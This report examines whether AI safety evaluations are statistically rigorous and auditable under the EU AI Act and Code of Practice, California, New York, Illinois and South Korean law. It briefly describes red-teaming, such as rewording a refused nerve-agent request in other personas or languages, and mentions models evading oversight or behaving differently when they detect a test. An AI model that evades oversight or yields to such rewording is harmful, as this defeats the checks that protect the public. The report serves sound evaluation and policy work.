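# Auditable, Quantified Safety Evaluation of General-Purpose AI Models: What Regulation Requires and Whether Statistical Practice Meets It

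## What a safety evaluation measures and what makes it auditable

A safety evaluation of an AI model tests what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined person can make it do, in areas where it could contribute to serious harm. Developers run these tests before they release a model and often afterwards. In the European Union, several US states and parts of Asia, the law now requires developers of the most capable models to test for serious risks, document the tests and report the results. Developers use the resulting numbers to support claims, for instance that a model gives a novice no meaningful help towards making a biological weapon. Regulators, customers and insurers then have to decide how far to believe those claims.

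The EU AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into many products. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) condenses the legal definition to broad training data, significant computing power and a wide range of tasks. The wide range of tasks makes testing hard. The same language model drafts letters, repairs software and answers questions about virology, and nobody can try every use, so the tester has to choose what to test. European regulators have made part of that choice in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. According to the Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025), the Code's Safety and Security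 chapter requires developers who follow it to always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control over the model; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation of people.

### The main kinds of evaluation

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced in full by the Future of Life Institute, gives eight examples of evaluation methods, four of which cover most of the range.

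A question set is a fixed list of questions with a fixed way of marking the answers. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Safety question sets often use harmful requests instead, and a person or a second model decides whether each reply was a refusal.

In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal and has to work through many steps unaided. A tester might put the model on a simulated company network with one planted weakness, let it try fifty times to reach a protected file, and count the successes. Such tasks come closer to what an attacker would want from the model, but they are expensive to build, so there are usually far fewer of them than questions in a question set.

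In red-teaming, the tester acts as an adversary. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the red-teamer asks again as a chemistry teacher, then as a novelist, then in another language, until the model complies or time runs out. A successful attack proves that the model can be made to give a harmful answer. How much a failed attack proves depends on how well the attack distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) illustrates this with two hypothetical attacks. The first works on nine out of ten unsafe models and one out of ten safe ones, so if it fails against the model under test, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. The second works on nine out of ten models of either kind, so its failure is no evidence of safety, even though its "attack success rate" on unsafe models is just as high. Kaur did not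 measure these rates on real attacks, but the reasoning does not depend on the particular figures.

The last of the four, the human uplift study, measures people's performance. Researchers might recruit a hundred volunteers without biology training, give half of them the model and internet access and the other half internet access only, and ask everyone to plan the same laboratory procedure. Expert graders mark each plan pass or fail without knowing which group it came from. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' pass rates. This method addresses the worry about novices more directly than any other, but it is slower than most.

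With all four, the number describes the model together with the set-up. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows how much the set-up can matter. The study defines a safety rate as the share of test cases to which a model responded safely, and compares the rate across scaffolds, meaning the software that surrounds a model and gives it tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite a model to repeat popular falsehoods, the rate was between 1 and 38 percentage points lower under a scaffold called map-reduce, depending on the model. A reader who sees only "the model's safety rate" cannot tell which scaffold it was measured under.

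### Why a score is an estimate

Take a model that answers 70% of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond correctly. Nobody cares about those 198 questions for their own sake. They are a sample, a limited number of cases that stand in for a much larger number of similar ones, and another 198 questions of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different score, perhaps 67% or 74%. The standard error is the typical size of that wobble. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the usual recipe: take the standard deviation of the individual results and divide it by the square root of the number of questions. When every answer is simply right or wrong, this comes to

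SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.70 × 0.30/198) ≈ 0.033,

or about 3.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 turns the standard error into a margin of about 6.4 points either way, and so into a 95% confidence interval that runs from roughly 64% to 76%. The 95% describes the method: if testers repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh questions, about 95 in 100 of the intervals computed in this way would contain the true value. Because of the square root, precision is costly. To halve the margin, a tester needs four times as many questions.

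The "true value" can be either the model's accuracy on exactly these 198 questions, which NIST calls "benchmark accuracy", or its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which NIST calls "generalized accuracy". Statisticians call the quantity a test is meant to estimate the estimand. The 6.4-point margin is appropriate for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because when the questions are fixed, the only uncertainty left is whether the model would give the same answers on another run. NIST's researchers found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If a report gives an interval without naming the estimand, readers therefore have to guess which quantity the interval refers to.

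A test can also miss a real difference. Its statistical power is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size if one exists. If a new version of a model has a true score of 75%, the old version had 70%, and the developer tests each on its own 198 questions, the usual formula gives only about a 20% chance of a statistically significant result. About four times in five, the developer will accurately report "no significant change", but that result is weak evidence that the score stayed the same. Raising the power to the customary 80% would take about 1,250 questions for each version.

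The difficulty is greater with dangerous behaviour, because the hoped-for result is often no harmful answers at all. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1 request in 100, the chance that 299 requests all produce harmless answers is just under 5%. A tester who sees 299 harmless answers can therefore rule out a harm rate of 1% or more with the conventional 95% confidence. Kaur points out that AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is easily large enough for this. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, however, all 520 prompts will produce harmless answers about 59% of the time, and the tester would need about 3,000 prompts to reach the same confidence. Kaur concludes, and the arithmetic supports this, that benchmarks of ordinary size suit common harms but are several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Safety benchmarks still seem useful, given how well 299 prompts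 work at a 1% harm rate, so critics who call them close to worthless seem to go too far. If anything, the calculation overstates what the tests can show, because it assumes that the prompts are approximately independent of one another, and five hundred rewordings of a few basic requests are not.

### Running a test and auditing a claim

ISO 9000:2015, as reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit*, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor obtains objective evidence and evaluates it to determine how far the audit criteria are fulfilled. An evaluation does not meet this definition just by having a large sample or a careful interval. The criteria come from outside the auditor's own judgement, and ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) mention legal requirements, published standards and an organisation's own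 policies as possible sources.

Accountants have worked with this idea the longest. *The five elements*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes an arrangement between three separate parties. One is responsible for some information, another examines it, and a third intends to rely on the conclusion. For an AI model, these would be the developer, the auditor and, say, a regulator. ICAEW also requires a subject that can be measured consistently, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report. In the report, the auditor gives an opinion, which is a reasoned conclusion about whether the information meets the criteria.

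A person who runs GPQA-Diamond reports a score, such as 70%. An auditor starts from the developer's claims, for example that the model stays below a danger threshold of 80% and that the testing followed the developer's published procedure. The auditor asks for the records, checks that the tested model is the released one, recomputes the score and the interval, looks for steps that the developer skipped, and gives an opinion. The auditor may well rerun some of the tests too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes in an audit both evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a model or a company, and verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Terms and definitions* describes an AI audit as an evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a normative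 framework, which a test alone does not have.

Independence does not make up for this lack either. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data hidden from their developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that this keeps test questions from leaking into training data and inflating the scores. This independent testing is valuable, but it produces comparative measurements of performance, and no one gives an opinion on whether a developer's safety claim meets a stated requirement. Conversely, an audit does not have to be external, since ISO allows an organisation to audit itself with staff who have no responsibility for the work under examination. An internal audit gives the public little assurance. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies know their own systems well but have a conflict of interest, while outsiders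 without that conflict often lack the access they need to judge the risk. How much assurance an audit gives depends a good deal on how companies and outsiders combine that knowledge with independence.

### What makes a claim auditable

A safety claim is auditable if an outsider can retrace each step from the model's raw outputs to their marks, the score, its interval, and finally the claim. The outsider should either get the same score and margin of error or be able to identify the step where the two calculations diverge.

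The chain for the 70% score would begin with 198 recorded answers, each with the exact prompt, model version and settings, followed by the 198 marks and the rule that produced them. Once the developer has stated the estimand and the formula, an outsider can calculate the score and the interval from those marks. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) lists what a developer should keep so that others can check such a result later, including item-level outputs and scores, prompts and tool conditions, the scorer's decisions, repeated responses and the build of the model. Totals, even for each subject area, are not enough because two models with equal totals can fail on different items. Where prompts or answers are too dangerous to publish, the paper suggests secure environments or independent auditors, so the outsider who retraces the score may be an inspector under a duty of confidence.

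Checking a result against the records is easier than rerunning the test, which requires the model and the full configuration. Someone with the 198 marks can confirm the 70% in a minute without access to the model, but will not learn that the model does worse when the same questions are formatted differently. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes that reports give the metric and prompting configuration next to every score, and name the languages and input types the developer tested, so that other researchers can reconstruct the evaluation. In interviews for a separate project, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), nearly all the technical evaluators and most of the policy participants asked whether anyone can independently rerun the test behind a reported score. The same project distinguishes complete reporting from rigour. A developer can document a bad test perfectly, and the result will still be wrong, but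 the documentation lets others find that out.

The final step, from a confidence interval to a safety claim, takes more than arithmetic. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish descriptive statements (the model achieves a certain score) from normative ones (the model is safe enough), and they find reproducibility weakest where the claims are normative. One of their sample claims is that a model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, another public question set. The margin of error would be nearly 5 points with 100 prompts and about 1.5 with 1,000, so a reader needs to know the number of prompts to judge how precise the figure is. To check the claim, an outsider would also need the prompts themselves, the marking rubric, the judging procedure and the version of the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that developers typically withhold the prompts and omit both the instructions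 to raters and the reason for the chosen threshold. Their table of these gaps is a judgement about typical practice, not a count of published reports, but the problem it identifies is plausible. A developer who does not explain why 94% is sufficient has not justified the conclusion that the model is safe enough.

The law asks for rigour. The Code requires evaluations that are accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. Its glossary lists large enough samples and statistical power among the ways a developer may show accuracy in the test setting, but the Code sets no minimum sample size or maximum interval width. When the developer estimates the risk itself, the Code accepts a purely qualitative answer such as "moderate", and the developer also decides what level of risk is acceptable. An auditor can check a number against a criterion, but two competent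 auditors might disagree about what counts as "moderate". It is therefore an open question whether the laws ever oblige anyone to produce a figure with a margin of error, and whether an outsider could recalculate the figures that developers do publish.

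## Which laws apply, to whom and from when

Whether a developer must produce a figure with a margin of error depends on which law applies. In most cases, four facts determine this: how much computation went into training the model, how much revenue the developer has, where people can use the model, and when the developer released it. The last three are usually on record, but training computation has to be estimated.

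Legislators count training computation in operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. The EU AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. California's is 10²⁶, ten times higher, as DLA Piper (2025) notes, and New York and Illinois have copied it. A common approximation for language models multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text) and then by six. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

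6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

That model is well over the European threshold but at only about a third of the American one. The state laws count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If the developer uses another 7 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.06 × 10²⁶ and the state laws apply. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns developers about this.

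Training computation is an imperfect proxy for capability because a more efficient training method can produce an equally capable model below the threshold. It is also hard for anyone outside the company to check, so an outsider who wants to retrace a safety claim may currently be unable to tell whether the law required the developer to make one. The California legislature seems to have had both problems in mind. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

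### The EU AI Act

The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer in California or Hangzhou that offers its model to customers in France is therefore covered. The classification does not depend on revenue.

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models of every size, with an exemption for some open-source ones. It requires technical documentation that covers the training and testing process and the evaluation results. The developer must provide this on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Article 51 covers models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its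 training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can still argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, to carry out and document adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks. It does not name the protocols. A developer that does not follow the Code must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

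These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. Under Article 111(3), a developer that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply. A company may therefore be selling a model from the spring of 2025 that does not yet have to comply alongside its successor from the spring of 2026, which had to comply from the day of its release.

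The EU postponed part of the AI Act in 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its recitals cite the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the changes. The main obligations for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now start in December 2027 or August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) lists the obligations for general-purpose models and the AI Office's enforcement powers as unchanged. The text supports this, since none of the 43 amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) alters Articles 51 to 55, the fines in Article 101 or the transitional rule for older models.

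One amendment matters for model testing because it changes the standing of codes of practice. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission must assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publish its assessment. Previously, the Commission shared this task with the European AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, and could also give a code general validity throughout the EU. The new wording omits that power, so the Code remains voluntary.

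Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer for a breach. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws are similar. California's SB 53 came first and has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that replaced most of it with California's wording. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though some of its duties start a year later.

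All three call a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations a frontier model and its maker a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory owned by a large group therefore counts as large, and a developer that first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes large in 2027.

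Only large frontier developers, those above the revenue threshold, must publish information about risk when they release a model. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, but the basic report covers only items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its own framework. The clauses on civil penalties for these reports also name only large frontier developers. Under these laws alone, a company with revenue of $300 million could release a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations without publishing any test results.

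The geographic reach of the state laws is less settled. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, exempts universities engaged in academic research and limits the law to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. California's law has no such territorial limit. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* notes that the governor presented California's law as a blueprint for places outside the state, while Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that a state law does not apply outside the state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes territorial wording only in the duty to register with the state, although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reads it as a limit on the whole Act.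 These differences are unlikely to matter much for a developer that offers its model throughout the United States.

#### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The states define catastrophic risk in the same terms, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

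This is narrower than the Code's list of risks and omits one of its four, harmful manipulation of people. As worded, the cyberattack clause covers attacks that the model carries out by itself, so a study of how much the model helps a human hacker would be relevant in Europe but might not be in California. The states also exclude information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (their term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A model's score on a virology question set includes answers it could have repeated from a textbook, so an uplift study with an internet-only comparison group comes closer to measuring what the statute covers.

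#### What the states require on risk assessments

Each law centres on a document called a frontier AI framework, which a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with. The framework must describe how the developer addresses ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies as a result, its use of third parties, and risks from its own internal use of the model. The developer chooses the thresholds. California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" these topics, while New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" them. Gluck thinks the change from "approaches" to "handles" may make no real difference, though it may suggest that New York expects more practical implementation.

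According to Gluck's comparison, neither the California law nor the New York law explicitly mandates specific tests, and it is unclear how much testing a developer must do to comply. But a large frontier developer that promises tests in its framework must carry them out, because failure to comply with the framework is itself a violation.

California and New York also require large frontier developers to send the authorities a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including unreleased ones. Developers must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which the developer specifies in California and the regulator must agree to in New York. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot use them to check published claims.

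New York's law was considerably stricter in its December 2025 version, which required developers to describe their testing procedures in detail, hire an independent auditor every year, and not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Cooley, the March amendments removed the audit and the ban on deployment, and replaced the old safety protocol with California's framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Some summaries of the law are out of date. Levi and colleagues, writing after the Illinois signing in July, still list a minimum of $100 million in computing costs and a 100-person threshold for catastrophic risk for New York, neither of which is in the amended law. S. 8828 is a more reliable source for deciding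 whether the law applies to a developer.

The March amendments also gave New York a regulator with power to write further rules. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may consider additional reporting or publication requirements where these would help safety and transparency. It could presumably require developers to publish sample sizes and confidence intervals without a new statute. California has no such regulator. Its Department of Technology can only recommend changes to definitions, which the legislature would have to enact.

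The Illinois law goes further than the other two in two respects. It requires summaries of risk assessments to be machine-readable, expressly to make claims about models easier to verify. This comes closest of any provision in the three laws to making claims auditable, but it covers only summaries, and nobody can recompute a score without the individual marks. Latham & Watkins note that Illinois is also the first state to require an annual independent audit of compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

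Illinois will require developers to publish transparency reports before it requires them to have the frameworks on which those reports depend. The reporting duty has no delayed start, so it begins with the Act in 2027, while the duty to publish a framework starts on 1 January 2028. Yet the reports must summarise assessments that the developer made under its framework. This gap may be harmless in practice, because a large frontier developer that is subject to the California law already has a framework and can summarise the assessments it made under that one.

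Illinois has the same maximum penalties as New York, and California caps penalties at $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, $1 million is 0.01% of its annual revenue. The European maximum for the same company would be 300 times as large, treating the euro and the dollar as equal.

### Federal measures and South Korea

No US federal statute imposes comparable duties. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI safety that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models before their release. Developers that accept the review must still comply with the state laws.

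Federal rules could later replace some of the state duties. All three states allow their authorities to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that a developer may follow instead, but in California and New York this applies only to incident reporting. In Illinois, complying with the federal rules can count as complying with the Act, to the extent that the developer meets them. Latham & Watkins suggests that a future federal framework might qualify if it included audits, incident reporting and risk assessment. The voluntary review does not appear to qualify, because Illinois accepts only federal rules that require independent third-party audits.

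Congress could also override state laws, as the White House urged it to do in March 2026, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Two proposals to watch are the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill, and the SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors outlined in November 2026. Neither is law as of early December 2026. The House bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the present session ends in early January 2027.

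South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires developers of AI systems above a computation threshold to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle, to maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A presidential decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A developer that ignores an order to stop or correct a violation of these requirements faces an administrative fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), the largest under the Act.

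### What the laws leave to the developer

The table sets the regimes side by side. For the three states, it describes the duties of large frontier developers.

| Regime | Trigger | Testing duty | Outside check | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | Above 10²⁵ operations (presumption) or Commission designation; model on the EU market | Evaluate with state-of-the-art protocols; document adversarial testing | Commission may evaluate the model | 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
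| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million | Follow own framework; publish summaries of risk assessments and results | None required | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million; link to New York | Follow own framework; publish summaries of risk assessments and results | None required | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
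| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million | Follow own framework; publish machine-readable summaries of risk assessments and results | Annual compliance audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| US order of June 2026 | New frontier models whose developers volunteer | None | Voluntary government review | 2 June 2026 | None |
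| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ operations | Identify, assess and mitigate risks over the life cycle | Ministry receives the results | 22 January 2026 | 30 million won |

None of these regimes prescribes a minimum sample size, a confidence interval or a tolerable error rate, though China does set numerical pass marks for generative AI services. The EU comes closest. It expressly requires evaluation, Annex XI of the Act requires the documentation to include evaluation criteria, metrics and results, and the Code adds a general standard of rigour. Even so, a developer could omit the margin of error and still provide everything the Annex lists. The Commission can amend the Annex, so it could close this gap without new legislation.

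California's SB 53 falls further short of its stated aim. The legislature declared in the act that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, yet the law sets no common format for results and no common measure of risk. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the bill took a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a court might find a bare percentage from a tiny sample misleading. But the prohibition exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer that followed common practice would have a decent defence.

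Numbers can still become legally binding in the states if a developer writes them into its own framework, which gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. Suppose one developer promises to make 1,000 attempts to draw a harmful answer from each new model but makes only 600, while another promises "appropriate testing" and makes 60. Neither gets a harmful answer. If the attempts are independent, the first developer can rule out a harm rate above about 0.5% with 95% confidence, and the second can rule out only a rate above about 4.9%. Despite its stronger evidence, the first developer has broken its framework and risks a penalty of up to $1 million, while the second has probably complied.

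## What the EU Code means by a rigorous evaluation

Developers rely on the Code for detail about testing because the EU AI Act provides little. Article 55 of the Act became law before anyone had written the "standardised protocols" it requires. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) noted that the EU was then the only jurisdiction to mandate evaluations of general-purpose models, and that no standards existed to ensure the quality of those evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* explains that legislators expected technical experts to fill in the details later.

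CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the two European standards bodies would speed up their work on AI standards to finish by the last quarter of 2026. But these standards cover only high-risk systems, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on standardisation. Bertuzzi (2025), writing for the regulatory news service MLex, reported that the Commission wanted to try out the Code before starting on standards for general-purpose models, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. Until then, the Code will probably be the closest thing to the protocols that Article 55 mentions.

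### The Code's legal status

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the voluntary Code, including Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Article 55 allows developers to rely on it until there is a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request.

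A harmonised standard would protect developers better than the Code because it brings a "presumption of conformity". If a developer follows the standard, the authorities have to prove that it has broken the law. According to the Commission's FAQ, only harmonised standards bring this benefit. The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could therefore accept that a signatory followed every measure and still conclude that its testing fell short of Article 55.

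### Three qualities and a list of examples

Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations in every modality relevant to the risk, such as text, images or audio. Signatories must choose methods that suit the model and the risk, and include open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour that nobody predicted. Under Appendix 3.1, signatories "will ensure" that they conduct evaluations with high scientific and technical rigour, which consists of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

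In the Code's glossary, internal validity means that results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free from methodological flaws that could undermine them. If a model completes only 40% of a set of hacking tasks because the simulated network keeps crashing, the result lacks internal validity. External validity means that the results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. If the network never crashes but has no alarms or human defenders, a score of 40% might be accurate but still be a poor proxy for how the model would perform against a real company. Reproducibility means that other people can obtain consistent results with the same data, techniques, code and conditions.

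For each quality, the glossary also gives examples of how a developer might demonstrate it. Internal validity, for instance, "may be shown" by large enough samples, statistical significance and power, repeated runs and detailed inspection of transcripts. The list opens with "e.g." and its last item follows "and/or", so a developer can use some of the examples and ignore others. The glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires, but the drafters did not use that word to introduce these lists.

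The Code does use "including" once in its list for internal validity. A developer who offers repeated runs as proof must make them under different conditions, "including" changes to individual parts of the test, such as the strength of the prompts, so ten identical runs would not count. The example on power is much easier to satisfy because it refers only to "measuring" power. A developer whose test has only a 20% chance of detecting an improvement can satisfy it by calculating and recording that figure.

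The definitions are stricter than the examples. Nobody could meet the standard "as accurate as scientifically possible" if it were taken literally, because a tester could always narrow the interval by writing more questions. The chapter's recitals rule out that reading, since they call for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, but they do not specify when a developer may stop testing.

### Turning the examples into checks

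The first two columns of the table below come from the glossary. An auditor needs something more definite than a list of examples, so the other two columns show one way to make each example checkable. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) adds to this material with a collection of practices that may promote the same three qualities, arranged by stage from design to documentation.

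| Quality | Example in the glossary | Check an auditor could perform | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Large enough samples | Recompute the interval and see whether it is narrow enough for the claim | Number of items and attempts; every mark |
| Internal validity | Statistical significance and power | Recompute both; confirm that the developer chose the difference to detect before testing | Dated analysis plan; marks for both models |
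| Internal validity | Disclosure of environmental parameters | Compare the disclosed settings with the logged ones | Configuration files; run logs |
| Internal validity | Control of confounding variables and spurious correlations | Look for other differences between the groups compared, such as unequal time limits | Settings for each group; records of how people or tasks were assigned |
| Internal validity | Keeping test data out of training | Search the training data for test questions and canary strings (unique markers placed in test files so that developers can filter them out) | Search access to the training data; test files |
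| Internal validity | Repeated runs under different conditions | Count the runs, confirm what changed and compare the scores | Results of every run, including discarded ones |
| Internal validity | Inspection of trajectories (records of each step the model took) and other outputs | Read a random sample and count crashes, refusals and marking errors | Full transcripts; reviewers' notes |
| Internal validity | Avoiding bias in labelling | Have a second person mark a random sample blind and calculate the agreement | Marking rubric; original marks |
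| Internal validity | Techniques that increase transparency, such as reasoning traces | Compare the model's written reasoning with its actions | Unedited reasoning traces; action logs |
| Internal validity | Measuring or reducing the model's ability to evade oversight | Compare results with and without signs that the model is in a test | Both sets of results and prompts |
| Internal validity | Disclosing how new evaluations are created and managed | Follow a sample of questions from first draft to final use | Version history; list of people with access |
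| External validity | Documenting the test environment | Inspect the environment and compare it with the description | Access to the environment; its documentation |
| External validity | Documenting differences from the real world | Ask a specialist to list the differences and compare the lists | Developer's list; the risk scenario |
| External validity | Diversity of the test environment | Count the distinct environments and compare scores across them | Scores for each environment |
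| Reproducibility | Peer review or independent reproduction | Compare the outsider's score and interval with the developer's | The outsider's report and raw results |
| Reproducibility | Secure release of data, code and documentation to the AI Office | Run the scoring code on the released outputs | The released files; a list of anything withheld |
| Reproducibility | Public interfaces, technical standards and tools | Repeat part of the test with the public tools | Tool versions; access to the model |

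Most of these checks establish whether the developer did something, and the auditor still has to judge whether it did enough. Labelling shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose two people each mark 200 answers as harmful or harmless and agree on 180 of them, or 90%. If each of them marks 90% of the answers as harmless, they would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is then

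κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The glossary mentions "reporting inter-annotator agreement" without specifying a measure or a minimum, so a developer could report the 90% and leave out the 0.44.

### Lighter tests and the state of the art

Appendix 3 applies to the full risk assessment, which a developer must carry out at least once before placing a model on the market. Measure 1.2 also requires "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated question sets, throughout the model's life, but exempts them from Appendix 3. The developer sets the trigger points for these evaluations, such as certain amounts of training computation, and must justify them in its framework. Depending on the results, it then tests more widely or in more depth, or begins a full assessment.

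The exemption is sensible, since full rigour at every stage of training would be very expensive. But it means that the timing of a rigorous test can depend on the result of a test with no quality standard. Suppose a developer begins a full assessment whenever a model's score rises by 10 points. If the true score has risen by 15 points, from about 43% to 58%, a developer who uses a fresh set of 50 questions each time will miss the rise roughly three times in ten. With 500 questions, the developer would miss it about one time in twenty. The compulsory assessment before release limits the damage, although a developer may use a model internally for months before then.

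The full assessment must be "state of the art", a standard that changes as research advances. The glossary defines best practice as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". A developer therefore cannot defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use it too. Leaving out confidence intervals would arguably fall short of the state of the art even if every developer did it, because NIST and other research bodies publish methods for computing them. The recitals allow a less advanced method where it can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, a model that fails elementary chemistry questions may not need an uplift study on chemical weapons.

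The standard also applies after release. A material improvement in evaluation methods is one reason a developer may have to update its Model Report, the document it gives the AI Office. Guidance from the international network of AI safety institutes may help show when methods have improved. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the AI Office belongs to the network and ran some of its cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes network guidance from 2026 on making evaluations comparable, drawing out a model's abilities and keeping appropriate logs.

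### How the figures disappeared from the drafts

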